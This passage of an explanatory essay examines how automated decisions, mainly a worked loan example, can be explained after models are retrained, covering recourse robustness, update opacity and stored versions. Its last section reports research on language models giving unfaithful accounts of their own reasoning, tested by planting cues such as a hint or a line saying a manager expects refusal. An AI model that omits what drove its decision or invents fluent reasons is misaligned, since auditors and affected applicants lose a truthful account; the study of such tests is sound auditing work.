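Here L measures how sharply the old model responds to changes in its inputs, and d is the distance between the old and new training data. C is a small constant, and γ is the strength of *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters during training. Making γ four times larger halves the first term. On the life expectancy data, raising γ from 0.001 to 0.01 reduced the average change in gradients from 0.150 to 0.003. A lender can therefore make its future explanations steadier, often with little loss of accuracy, but it has to decide to do so before training.

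An average over all transactions can hide changes in the cases people ask about. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) tracked how SHAP divided importance among features from month to month, using a measure that is 0 when nothing changes. With a fixed model, the measure averaged 0.012 for all transactions and 0.057 for fraudulent ones. With monthly retraining, it rose to 0.037 and 0.074. The explanations of fraud cases shifted quite a lot even when the model stayed the same, presumably because the frauds themselves changed.

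*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) distinguishes changes in explanations that reflect healthy adaptation to new borrower behaviour from instability caused by noise. This distinction matters little to someone asking about an old refusal, because in both cases the new explanation describes the updated model rather than the one that made the decision.

Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, tested whether explanations carry over from one version of a model to another. He used card transactions in which more than half the input features had shifted over time, with no sign of concept drift. He measured an explanation's faithfulness by replacing its five highest-ranked features with typical values and seeing how much the fraud detector's score moved. Explanations from the old model still identified features that mattered to the retrained one,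 but they were consistently less faithful than fresh explanations from the retrained model. The gap did not widen from one period to the next. Ozechi concludes that an explanation belongs with the model that produced it. He applied old explanations to a new model, while our auditor would be using a new model to explain an old decision, but there is no obvious reason to expect that to work better.

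Counterfactual explanations are especially fragile, because a method that looks for the smallest sufficient change stops right at the model's cut-off. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) split an income dataset in half and trained a small decision tree on each half to imitate retraining. Both trees predicted that one person earned $50,000 a year or less, and the rules they applied differed only in the limit on capital gains, which was 5,095.5 in the first tree and 5,119 in the second. A capital gain of 5,100 would therefore have changed the first tree's prediction but not the second's. This single example doesn't show how often such explanations fail.

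### Keeping the old model or its explanation

The most complete remedy is to keep every version of the model. The loan formula is only three numbers and a cut-off. Even a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so a year of daily versions would fill about 5 terabytes, which a bank could easily store. Keeping the versions working is harder, because each one needs the code that prepared its inputs, the right software libraries and perhaps the same kind of processor, since rounding can differ between processors.

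The lender must also know which copy of the model made the decision. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that two hospitals may start with the same system and each update it on data from their own patients. After a few months, the two copies can give different diagnoses for the same symptoms. If the record lists only "version 2", an auditor would not know which copy to examine.

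A second option is to keep a full copy at regular intervals, such as every month, and the updates in between. If each update is a list of changes to the parameters, the lender can rebuild any version exactly. For example, version 2 of the loan model is version 1 with 0.2 added to the weight on debt and 0.1 added to the constant. But an update that changes every parameter takes up about as much space as a full copy, so this method saves much space only when updates are small or easy to compress. Alternatively, the lender could store the new training data and settings and repeat the training when needed. This takes less space if the data is small, but the repeated training may not produce quite the same model. With either method, if the lender loses one update, it can't rebuild any version from that update up to the next full copy.

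The simplest option is to store an explanation when the system makes the decision. For our applicant, a few lines would be enough: a score of −0.5, cases A, B and C with their distances, and the income of £35,000 that would have led to approval. The lender could keep these lines after deleting version 1. But the lender has to guess what people will ask. If the applicant's lawyer wants to know what would have happened with both slightly more income and slightly less debt, the stored explanation won't contain the answer. An auditor also can't test whether the explanation was faithful or redo it with a better method.

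A lender that can't keep both the old version of a model and its stored explanations should keep the version for as long as people can contest its decisions. The lender can use that version to produce new explanations, but can't rebuild it from the stored ones. If the lender also keeps the explanations, an auditor can check them against the version that supposedly produced them.

### Stored representations belong to one version

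A lender that compares cases by their representations may have saved the representations of its past cases years ago to make searches faster. After an update, the saved representations no longer match the ones the new network produces.

In the earlier example of a network with two neurons in its last hidden layer, the applicant's activations were 5 and 1, Case F's were 5 and 0, and Case G's were 1 and 1. Case F was the nearest by activation, at a distance of 1. Suppose the lender retrains, and the new network is the same as the old one except that the two neurons are swapped, along with their weights. Everyone gets the same output as before, but the applicant's activations are now 1 and 5. The distance to Case F's saved activations is now 6.4 and the distance to Case G's is 4, so the search returns Case G. If the lender runs Case F through the new network, its activations become 0 and 5,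 and its distance from the applicant is 1 again.

The lender therefore has to recompute every stored case after each update or label each set of representations with the model version that produced it. Recomputing means running the whole case store through the network. Keeping old sets takes only a little more space. A million cases with fifty numbers each take up about 200 megabytes per version at four bytes per number.

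Recomputing the representations with the new network makes searches consistent, but the results describe the new network. To explain an old decision, the auditor needs the old network's representations of the applicant and the stored cases. If the lender has deleted the old network, the saved representations are useful only if the applicant's is among them. The auditor must also leave out any cases the lender added after the decision.

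### Update opacity

An update can also confuse people who use a system every day. Hatherley describes a doctor who enters a patient's symptoms and history into a diagnostic system and gets one diagnosis. After an update, the doctor sees another patient who is the same in every relevant respect and gets a different diagnosis. This is a case of update opacity if even experts who inspect the system cannot explain why the two versions give different diagnoses. Update opacity is a special case of being unable to explain a particular output, and it concerns the relation between two versions of a model.

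This definition doesn't cover our applicant's case, because both versions refuse her. It would cover Case C's borrower if the formulas were hidden, because version 1 approves that borrower with a score of 0.2 and version 2 refuses them with a score of 3.1 − 4.08 + 0.6 = −0.38.

Update opacity matters because people learn from experience when to rely on a system. Hatherley cites a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that updates disrupted this knowledge and that human-machine teams performed much worse until the people adjusted. The newer answer also isn't always better, so a doctor who can't see why the diagnosis changed doesn't know which version to believe.

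Hatherley argues that ordinary post-hoc explanations cannot reduce update opacity, because they describe how the current version works and not how its predecessor worked. This is true of any single explanation, but if the lender has kept version 1, an auditor can explain both versions with the same method and compare the results, which should reveal something about what changed. However, both explanations may be approximations. If each is slightly wrong in its own way, a difference between them may come from the explanation method instead of the update.

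One objection is that worrying about update opacity holds machines to a double standard. Human experts change their minds without telling their colleagues why, and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing the reasons. Hatherley replies that unexplained changes do harm in those cases too. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, recommendations on protective equipment kept changing without clear reasons, which confused doctors and made them distrustful. He also gives several reasons to worry more about machines: an expert can answer questions about why her advice has changed, small updates can change a model's behaviour dramatically, people tend to defer to automated advice, and one model can affect millions of decisions at once.

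The point about answering questions is weaker than it looks, because if Wick is right about human experts, an expert's account of why she changed her mind may also be a plausible reconstruction. The points about scale and sudden changes don't depend on how well experts understand their own reasoning.

### Explanations that compare two versions

Hatherley's first remedy is the *bi-factual* explanation, which accounts for the difference between two things that both happened, such as the outputs of two versions of the model.

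For Case C, such an explanation is easy to compute. The score fell by 0.58 between the versions. The heavier weight on debt lowered it by 0.2 × 3.4 = 0.68, and the larger constant raised it by 0.1. These two changes account for the entire drop, but they don't show why the lender's new training data made debt count for more, which is a question for training data attribution.

*REASONX* can search for changes to an input that would alter the output of two decision trees at once, which shows an auditor which counterfactual explanations hold for both versions of a model. To use it on any other kind of model, including an opaque one, the auditor first has to fit a tree that imitates the model. In one of State and colleagues' tests, such a tree agreed with the model on 92.1 per cent of cases. When the trees are that inexact, a small difference between their cut-offs could come from the imitation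 rather than from the models.

Hatherley himself expects bi-factual explanations to share the weaknesses of other post-hoc methods. They might give people false confidence and would add to busy doctors' reading.

### Update reports

The second remedy is to publish a report with each update. It might describe changes in accuracy, the mix of people in the training data and known biases. Hatherley doubts that this would help much. A developer who updates a model every other day could hardly keep up with the reports, and general facts about a model don't explain why one diagnosis changed.

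An auditor who arrives months after a decision has more time to read than someone who has to act on the output straight away. A dated series of reports on the model could show the auditor which version was in use and what its makers thought had changed.

In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) set a threshold to avoid sending users too many reports. The operator measures several properties of the system when it goes into use and again after every update. If the distance between the two sets of measurements exceeds the threshold, the operator has to tell users about the update. Suppose a lender tracks accuracy, which rises from 0.80 to 0.85 after an update, and the share of applicants it refuses, which rises from 0.40 to 0.48. The differences add up to 0.13, so with a threshold of 0.10 the lender would have to notify users.

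The rule can only detect changes in what the operator measures. In Ferrario and Hatherley's own example, a hospital system that helps doctors decide where to treat stroke patients becomes slightly more accurate overall after an update, but recommends transferring some elderly patients more often. An operator that tracked only overall accuracy would send no notice. The rule also compares each update with the original system, so if one update changes the system a lot and the next changes it back, the second needs no notice, even though users may have got used to the first.

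Ferrario and Hatherley also imagine a later review of a decision made four days after the update. A junior doctor who didn't know about the update kept a patient under observation when the patient should have gone to a specialist centre, and the patient got worse. The provider can show that the system still met its requirements, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived. Neither can show that this doctor knew what had changed. A reviewer would therefore need each update notice and a record of who received it.

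According to Ferrario and Hatherley, under the AI Act a provider of a high-risk system that continues to learn can have planned changes assessed in advance, and these changes then don't require a new assessment. An auditor might therefore find a plan for the updates but no separate assessment of the version that made the decision.

### Compatibility

The third remedy is to restrict the updates. The *compatibility score*, which Hatherley takes from Bansal and colleagues, is the share of the old version's correct outputs that the new version also gets right. A lender could measure it by testing both versions on, say, 100 past loans whose outcomes it knows.

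| | Version 2 right | Version 2 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Version 1 wrong | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The compatibility score is 72 ÷ 80 = 0.90. Accuracy has risen from 80 to 85 per cent, but version 2 misclassifies eight people whom version 1 classified correctly. A borrower like Case C, who repaid but whom version 2 would refuse, could be one of them.

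The score doesn't show how many answers changed. Since there are only two possible answers, the two versions give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong, which happens for 72 + 7 = 79 loans. Version 2 gives the other 21 borrowers a different answer than version 1 did. Someone who had learned to predict version 1 would be surprised by all 21, including the 13 improvements.

A lender could raise the score by penalising new errors during training, but Hatherley reports that higher compatibility tends to reduce the gain in accuracy. Calculating the score also requires correct answers, which may not exist. He gives the example of sepsis, which has no universally accepted definition or diagnostic test. The lender has a similar problem with refused applicants, because it never learns whether they would have repaid.

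Compatibility between versions helps users adapt to the new model, but it doesn't help an auditor explain the old one, because two versions may produce the same output for different reasons.

Because all three remedies have limits, Hatherley suggests that readable models may often be the best choice where the stakes are high. The loan example partly supports him, since anyone can subtract one formula from the other, but only if the lender has kept the old formula.

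### Attribution when a model learns in rounds

Training data attribution gets harder when a lender updates a model by continuing to train it on new data, because the order of the data starts to matter and later rounds can overwrite what the model learned earlier.

The line y = θx from the earlier example shows both effects. Fitting it to (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6) together gave a slope of 1.643. If the lender instead fits the first two points, the slope is 1. If it then continues training on the third point alone until the line fits it, the slope becomes 2, and the first two points no longer affect it. If the lender trains on the third point first and the other two afterwards, the slope ends at 1, so the same three points can produce three different models.

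If the auditor applies the influence function, which assumes a single training run, to the final slope of 2, it goes badly wrong:

| Point removed | Influence estimate of the slope | Slope after repeating both rounds without the point |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2.071 | 2.000 |
| (2, 2) | 2.286 | 2.000 |
| (3, 6) | 2.000 | 1.000 |

Only the third point mattered, but the estimate assigned influence to the other two points and none to the third. The line fits the third point perfectly, so the gradient at that point is zero, which makes its estimated influence zero.

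TracIn could detect the effect of the third point if the lender had saved checkpoints during the second round. But it would also count the first two points' effects from the first round, even though the second round erased those effects. Real networks have many more parameters and usually forget only part of what they learned, so the errors should be less extreme than in this example.

The direct test is to go back to the checkpoint before the example first appeared, leave the example out and repeat every later round in the original order. If a loan entered the data in the third of twenty rounds, the lender has to repeat eighteen rounds. The order must stay the same because, as Hatherley notes, changing it can substantially change the final model.

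To explain an old refusal, the auditor should trace the model's training only up to the version that made it. Loans added to the data later can't have contributed, but a method applied to the current model might still attribute the refusal to one of them.

### When someone's data has been deleted

The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions such as data needed for legal claims. Suppose the borrower in Case A has their data erased under this right after our applicant is refused. A search of the case store now returns B, C and E. Two of the three still defaulted, but the nearest case is almost twice as far away as A was, so the refusal looks less well supported than it did at the time.

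A lender can sometimes still work out how much a deleted record contributed to a decision. In the earlier example of a linear formula fitted to the five stored loans, the applicant's score was 0.404. If Case A's record is deleted but the lender has kept that score or the fitted formula, it can train again on the remaining four loans, get 0.184 and attribute the difference of 0.220 to Case A. If the borrower in Case B also has her record deleted, training on the last three loans gives 0.019. The lender can then tell that A and B together contributed 0.385, but not how much each contributed. With a neural network, random variation between training runs could easily hide effects of this size.

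If the lender has kept neither the old score nor the old model, it has nothing to compare the new result with. It can't recreate the original model because part of the training data is gone. Gradient-based methods also fail for Case A, because the lender can't compute the deleted record's gradient without the record.

Deletion can also conflict with keeping old versions. Deleting Case A from the store does not remove its effect on version 1's parameters. If the lender also had to remove that effect, it would have to retrain or discard version 1, and the auditor would lose the model used to refuse the applicant. As a compromise, the lender could measure a record's effect on any disputed decisions before deleting it, and keep only the results and the date of deletion. An auditor would then have to trust the lender's measurements, because nobody could repeat them.

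## How long an explanation stays true for the person who received it

If the lender tells the refused applicant that an income of £35,000 would have been enough, she will probably read this as advice about her next application. She may need months to act on it, and the advice can go out of date in that time.

### What makes a good counterfactual explanation

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, give the standard definition. If model M refuses an input x, the counterfactual explanation is

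the x′ with the smallest distance d(x, x′) such that M(x′) = approve

A counterfactual is *valid* if the model gives it the desired outcome and *close* if it is near the original input. It should also be *plausible*, meaning it resembles real cases with that outcome, and *achievable*, meaning the person can make the change. A counterfactual that requires the applicant to be ten years younger is not achievable.

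These requirements can conflict. By Euclidean distance, her closest counterfactual is an income of £32,500 with a debt ratio of 37.5 per cent, at a distance of 0.35. A counterfactual with an income of £35,000 changes only one feature but is farther away, at 0.5. It is also not very plausible, because the nearest stored loan is Case A, whose borrower defaulted. If she kept her income and cut her debt ratio to 35 per cent, a change of the same size, the nearest loan would be Case C, whose borrower repaid.

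It can also be hard to tell which actions would produce the recommended change. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) note in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that someone can increase their income by changing jobs, working more hours or getting a raise. If a model also counts length of employment, changing jobs could raise the applicant's income but would shorten her length of employment, so she could reach the advised income and still be refused by the same model. If she waited for a raise instead, both would increase, and a raise of less than £5,000 might be enough.

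### When retraining moves the target

If she reapplies a year later with an income of £35,000 and the same debt ratio, version 2 will refuse her because it requires £42,000. In *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, Ferrario and Loi (2020) use the title phrase for cases like this, in which someone does what the explanation recommended but doesn't get the expected result because the model has been retrained. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) reports that updating a model after the data changes could invalidate the advice of leading methods, including those that model how one feature affects another.

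Sometimes the advice helps cause the model update. Barocas and colleagues mention that a lender's explanations may lead large numbers of borrowers to change their behaviour. For example, if many applicants reach £35,000 through temporary overtime and then default, the lender's next model may require a higher income. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) sets a standard for this situation. The retrained model must accept everyone the original model would have accepted after they followed the advice, however much of the new training data comes from such people.

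### Adding a margin

One way to make advice last longer is to ask for more than the current model requires. Instead of the nearest input that today's model approves, a robust method looks for the nearest input that a randomly chosen future model would approve with at least a given probability:

probability that M′(x′) = approve, for M′ drawn from the set S, is at least p

The set S contains the changed models that the method guards against. Some methods set p to 1, which requires the result to be an approval under every model in S.

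Suppose the lender wants its advice to stay valid after any change of up to 0.05 in each of the three numbers in version 1. In the worst case, the weight on income falls to 0.95, the weight on debt rises to 1.05 and the constant falls to 0.45. With a debt ratio of 40 per cent, she would need an income of (1.05 × 4.0 − 0.45) ÷ 0.95 = 3.95, or about £39,500. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced ROAR, a method that similarly guards against the worst allowed change to a linear model.

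| Change allowed in each number | Income she is told to reach | Score under version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | £35,000 | −0.70 |
| 0.05 | £39,500 | −0.25 |
| 0.10 | £44,400 | 0.24 |

The smaller margin costs her £4,500 and still fails. The larger one succeeds but exceeds what version 2 requires by £2,400. It succeeds partly by luck, because the weight on debt changed by 0.2, twice what the margin allowed for, and the other two numbers happened not to change to her disadvantage.

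Recent methods let the lender choose a probability instead of a limit on the model's numbers. Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change*, describe one called BetaRCE, which they presented at a conference in 2025. It works with any kind of model:

1. Choose the kind of change to guard against, such as retraining with a different random seed or on a random resample of the data.
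2. Train a number of models with changes of that kind. Their experiments used 32.
3. Run the proposed counterfactual through all of them and count the approvals.
4. From this count, calculate a cautious lower bound on the probability that another such model would approve it.
5. If the bound is too low, search outwards from the counterfactual for the nearest one that passes.

The method calculates the bound from a beta distribution whose two parameters both start at 0.5. It adds 1 to the first parameter for each approval and 1 to the second for each refusal. The bound is the value that a draw from this distribution exceeds with 95 per cent probability. If all 32 models approve, the bound is about 0.94. If one refuses, it drops to about 0.88, so a lender that wants a 90 per cent guarantee needs all 32 approvals.

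*Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) also offers a probabilistic guarantee, by requiring the model's prediction for the counterfactual to be confident and low in variance.

### What the margin costs

The extra effort depends on the kind of change to the model. Stępka and colleagues tested BetaRCE on data about home-equity credit, aiming for a 90 per cent chance that an explanation would stay valid. Distance here is the sum of the changes to all features.

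| Kind of retraining | Distance without margin | Still valid | Distance with margin | Still valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random seed | 2.78 | 75% | 2.91 | 90% |
| Resampled data | 2.78 | 79% | 4.50 | 88% |

For a new random seed, the margin required almost no extra change from applicants. For resampled data, applicants would have had to change their circumstances about 60 per cent more to gain nine percentage points, and the result still fell slightly short of the target. Stępka and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the method's confidence level, which allows for occasional misses.

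A guarantee also covers only the changes it was designed for. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested six robust methods against the same eight kinds of model change on four datasets. One method guarantees its advice against small random changes to a network's parameters. On breast cancer data, 94 per cent of its counterfactuals remained valid after such changes, but only 11 per cent did when the network was retrained from a different random start. Across the datasets, the small parameter changes altered 0.95 per cent of the models' predictions, while retraining on resampled data altered 4.9 per cent.

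The most reliable method in that comparison, RobX, moves the counterfactual towards a training case around which the model's approvals are stable. At least 99.4 per cent of its advice stayed valid after each kind of change on each dataset. But its stricter setting produced the most distant counterfactuals and was no more robust than the milder one.

This burden doesn't fall equally on everyone. Ganesh and colleagues argue that robust methods push people towards regions of the data where favourable outcomes dominate, and that these regions tend to reflect how the majority behaves. In tests on 36 datasets, settings whose advice stayed valid more often usually also had larger gaps between demographic groups in the burden of following it. This measure of burden combines the average distance with how often the model rejects the group. With some methods, the gaps kept widening after the advice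 had become as durable as it could.

### When the model keeps changing

A margin designed for one update may not last through many. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) reports that existing robust methods become more fragile over time, in proportion to the strength of the trend in the data.

Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, tested RobX under repeated updates. They trained a model on 1,000 samples, generated the advice, and then updated the model on 2,000 further samples with gradual concept drift. They used three artificial data streams and two kinds of model, logistic regression and a decision tree that adapts as data arrives. The table gives the share of advice left unchanged that was still valid at the end.

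| Stream | Logistic regression | Adaptive tree |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating Hyperplane | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Sine | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SEA | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In the first stream, the boundary between the two classes rotates steadily in one direction. So a method whose advice stayed valid after almost any single update could still lose about two-thirds of that advice after many. The 0.35 is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 0.34, so it is a poor guide to how any one run would end. These shares also exclude cases that the latest model would approve without any change, since those people no longer need advice.

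### Repairing old advice

Kostrzewa and colleagues then tried to repair the advice as the model changed. After every ten samples, their procedure checks each counterfactual:

1. If the current model approves the original input, retire the advice.
2. If the model still approves the counterfactual with a probability of at least 0.6, normally leave it alone.
3. Otherwise, move the counterfactual a short distance. The direction combines a correction with a pull, half as strong, back towards the original input.

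They compared two corrections. One moves the counterfactual towards nearby recent cases that had the desired outcome. The other makes small random changes to the counterfactual to find which direction raises the model's probability, then moves it that way. It also occasionally moves the counterfactual towards recent cases.

If we apply the second correction to our applicant's advice, using the study's settings, ten steps change the target from £35,000 with a debt ratio of 40 per cent to about £36,500 with a debt ratio of 35 per cent, which version 2 approves. The number of steps means little here, because the study scaled its features differently. The original advice was only about income, so after spending a year raising hers, the applicant would now learn that she also has to reduce her debts.

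In the experiments, repair with the first correction left 99 to 100 per cent of the advice valid at the end for every stream and model, and repair with the second left 95 to 100 per cent valid. In a timing test on the hardest stream, 200 rounds of repair took less than three seconds, while running RobX once from scratch took more than eight.

But a much simpler method, which waited until the end and picked the nearest case to which the latest model gave the desired outcome, also produced valid advice every time. On the hardest stream with logistic regression, this advice was about half as far from the original input as the repaired advice, but it was less plausible. Only about half of the recent cases around it had the desired outcome, compared with at least 92 per cent for the repaired advice. The main benefit of repair over starting again was therefore plausibility.

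The study used only artificial data streams, which had few features and changed gradually. Kostrzewa and colleagues call it an initial proof of concept. They also measured distance from the person's original position, but someone who has already followed half of the old advice needs the shortest route from her current position.

### Who should bear the change

If the advice includes a margin, the applicant does more than the current model requires, while repair leaves the extra work until the requirements change. The lender could instead take on some of the burden by honouring the advice it gave.

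Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations, want the law to treat such explanations as promises. A lender would have to approve an applicant who made the recommended changes, even if its model had changed since. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, defend a similar position, arguing that people can't make long-term plans if the rules change while they are following them. Their example is a student who retakes classes for a year to reach a grade threshold, then finds that the university has raised it.

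They suggest two legal models. In the United States, a law is not binding if it retroactively disadvantages an accused person. By analogy, advice should be valid forever or carry an expiry date. The European principle of *lex mitior* applies whichever rule is milder, so someone with old advice would be protected from stricter rules but could benefit from looser ones. If neither rule is clearly stricter, the person chooses. Neither of the two loan formulas is clearly stricter, because version 2 is harder on most borrowers but gives a higher score to anyone with a debt ratio below 5 per cent.

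Institutions can have good reasons not to honour old advice indefinitely. If borrowers with £35,000 and a debt ratio of 40 per cent have started defaulting because of a recession, approving our applicant could cost the lender money and leave her with a debt she can't repay. Ganesh and colleagues say that lending to people who are extremely unlikely to repay can be predatory. When places are limited, as in university admissions, promises may be impossible to keep. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) warns that if the advice is too easy to follow, more people may follow it than there are places.

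Ganesh and colleagues propose sharing the burden. When the lender updates its model, it trains several that are about equally accurate and deploys the one that keeps the most old advice valid. If each model would approve a given person with probability p, the chance that at least one of k models does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With ten models, this raises a 50 per cent chance of approval to 99.9 per cent, but a 2 per cent chance to only 18 per cent. It therefore helps borderline applicants most and rarely forces the approval of a very weak one.

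The formula treats each person separately, but the lender can deploy only one model, and the model that protects one applicant may fail another. It also assumes that the lender can sample fairly from all the suitable models, which current methods don't ensure. In the experiments, choosing among ten or a hundred models kept more advice valid, but the old and new data were two parts of the same dataset. If borrowers' behaviour had really changed, there might be no accurate model that kept the old advice valid. The protection also applies only to that lender, whereas advice with a margin may improve the applicant's chances with other lenders.

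A cheaper option is to notify the applicant when an update invalidates the advice she received. This could stop her from pursuing an outdated target, but it wouldn't compensate her if she had already changed jobs. When the advice comes from a third party who can't bind the lender, such as an independent coach, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano ask for at least a clear warning that the rules may change.

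For a lender that gives the advice itself, an expiry date seems the best compromise. It limits how long the lender must accept the risk and tells the applicant how long she has to act on the advice. The date has to be realistic. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* argues that advice that lasts only until the next round of decisions gives people a false sense of agency, and suggests using records of when past applicants reapplied to estimate how long people need.

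The lender would also have to decide what counts as following the advice. If the applicant returns in time with £35,000 and a debt ratio of 40 per cent, a copy of the original letter is enough to decide her case. If she returns with £34,000 and 39 per cent, version 1 would give her a score of exactly 0 and approve her, but the letter doesn't cover that combination. To treat her fairly, the lender needs to keep version 1 until the last advice based on it has expired.

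## When a language model is asked to explain itself

A lender that decides loans with a language model can do something that a lender with a formula can't, which is ask the model for its reasons. Suppose such a model reads our applicant's file and writes "refuse". The lender could then offer her any of three texts as an explanation:

- the *reasoning trace*, which is the intermediate text the model wrote before its answer
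- the model's reply when someone asks it, three months later, why it refused her
- a narrative that another language model writes from feature scores, such as the shares of the output that SHAP assigns to income and debt

These texts can sound equally convincing, but they come from different calculations. Only the reasoning trace existed when the model decided. A different trace could have led to a different answer, because a language model generates each token from all the text before it. But the trace is incomplete. Most of the calculation happens inside the network's layers, and something in the file can affect the answer without appearing in the trace. The lender may not have the trace, since Solozobov found the model's reasoning hidden in all six formats he examined.

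### A later answer is a new calculation

When someone asks the model why it refused the applicant, the software runs the model again on a new prompt. Answering a question doesn't change a model's parameters, and the computer normally discards the internal numbers from the original run. The model can therefore use only what is in the new prompt and what it learned in training.

If the prompt contains only the application and the word "refuse", the model has to work out why someone might refuse such an application, which it could also do for a decision it never made. An auditor can check this by showing the model an application it approved, telling it that it refused the application, and asking why. If it produces fluent reasons for the imaginary refusal, its reasons for the real one deserve little trust. Adding the old reasoning trace to the prompt lets the model summarise it, but the summary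 is no better as evidence than the trace itself.

A new calculation can still be informative, because the same model version, given the same application, may repeat much of the original calculation and draw on it in its explanation. But the lender may have switched to a newer version, which would then be explaining another model's refusal. Chance may also have affected the original answer. Suppose the model gave "refuse" a probability of 0.55 and "approve" 0.45, and a random draw selected "refuse". When asked to explain the refusal, the model will probably write about the applicant's debts. If the draw had selected "approve", it would probably have written about her income. Neither explanation would show how close the decision was.

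### Testing an explanation with a planted cue

Researchers test these explanations by adding something to the input that changes the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue added, such as "Hint: A".
3. If the answer has changed to A, see whether the explanation mentions the hint.

A lender could test a model's explanation by adding the line "The branch manager expects a refusal" to a file that the model would otherwise approve. If the model then refuses the loan and cites only debt, its explanation has left out the added line, which affected the decision. The lender should run both versions of the file several times, because random sampling alone can change the answer.

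Passing the test doesn't show that the rest of the explanation is true. A model could also pass by mentioning every hint it receives, including those that had no effect. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) therefore use a stricter version in *Introspective Coupling*. They ask the model how its answer would change without the hint, and count the reply as correct only if it is right about both whether the answer would change and what it would be.

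The researchers used three kinds of task: multiple-choice questions with a hint, Reddit posts whose writers the model had to judge, and requests that the model might refuse depending on the user's stated role. The hint task follows a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which they cite as evidence that models' explanations are not reliably faithful without special training.

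Without such training, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, explained itself correctly in only 14 to 18 per cent of cases, even after seeing a few worked examples. The Reddit and refusal tasks have two possible answers and therefore four possible explanations, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The lower score suggests that the model had trouble with the form of the question as well as with its own behaviour, so the result may understate what it can do. Larger models may also do better.

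### Training a model to describe its own behaviour

Guo and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to explain itself. They recorded its answers with and without each cue, wrote the correct explanations, and trained it to produce them. A penalty during training kept its ordinary answers close to the original ones. The answers still changed somewhat, so they could check whether the explanations matched the original model or the trained one.

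On the hint questions, 88 per cent of the explanations matched the trained model's own behaviour and 78.5 per cent matched the original model's, although all the training examples described the original. Where the two models' behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79 per cent of the time on the hint questions, 82 per cent on the Reddit posts and 63 per cent on the refusals. Guo and colleagues call this *introspective coupling*.

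One possible reason is that the new behaviour was easier to explain. To test this, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model to explain the trained model's behaviour. The copy was right 78.5 per cent of the time, well below the 88 per cent the trained model scored when explaining itself. The trained model also hadn't started giving a single answer that would be easy to guess.

Without the penalty, the model's behaviour drifted much further, and its explanations matched the original model better than the trained one. The source of the examples mattered less than the penalty. Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen on explanations of another model, Llama-3.1-8B, which agreed with Qwen's in only 53 per cent of cases. Qwen then explained itself correctly 69 per cent of the time. This was worse than before, but its explanations still matched its own behaviour better than that of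 Llama or the original Qwen.

Another test involved copying the model's internal numbers from one run into another. Copies that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the explanation reuses part of the calculation that produces the answer, which may or may not be true when an ordinary model explains its answer afterward.

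The explanations also followed changes from other training. In one test, Guo and colleagues mixed in warm, empathetic conversations, which tend to make a model agree with users more. In another, they taught the model answers to nonsense questions without showing it how to explain those answers. The model correctly explained 90.5 per cent of the answers it had been taught and 79.8 per cent of its answers to new nonsense questions. A model without training on nonsense questions explained these answers only at chance level.

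All the other training ran alongside the explanation training, so the experiments don't show what would happen if a lender trained its model to explain itself and then updated it a year later. Each model also learned only one task and one form of question. The method needs cues that sometimes change the answer and sometimes don't, and these can be hard to find for a model that refuses nearly every harmful request. Guo and colleagues add that some results conflict with their account of when coupling arises, and that nobody knows whether faithful explanations would survive in a model that had learned to deceive.

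Coupling between a model's explanations and its behaviour is a drawback when explaining an old decision if the lender has since updated the model, because the explanation will follow the new behaviour. An auditor who still has the old version can treat its explanation as a suggestion about which cue to remove from the input before rerunning the model.

### Narratives written from feature scores

A language model that writes a narrative from feature scores may misrepresent them, and the scores themselves may misrepresent the model that made the decision. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked whether well-written narratives of this kind help.

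One study used a model that forecasts a French household's weekly electricity consumption. SHAP scored the inputs to each forecast, and two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned the scores into short narratives, using a method that had been rated highly for quality in an earlier study. Judges then did five tasks with and without the narratives, always with access to the inputs, the forecast and the SHAP scores.

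| Task | Right without narrative | Right with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how wrong a forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in a separate experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast moves if the inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise forecasts made from corrupted inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The first four differences could easily be due to chance. The ranges of uncertainty are wide, though, so the study can't rule out a moderate benefit on those tasks.

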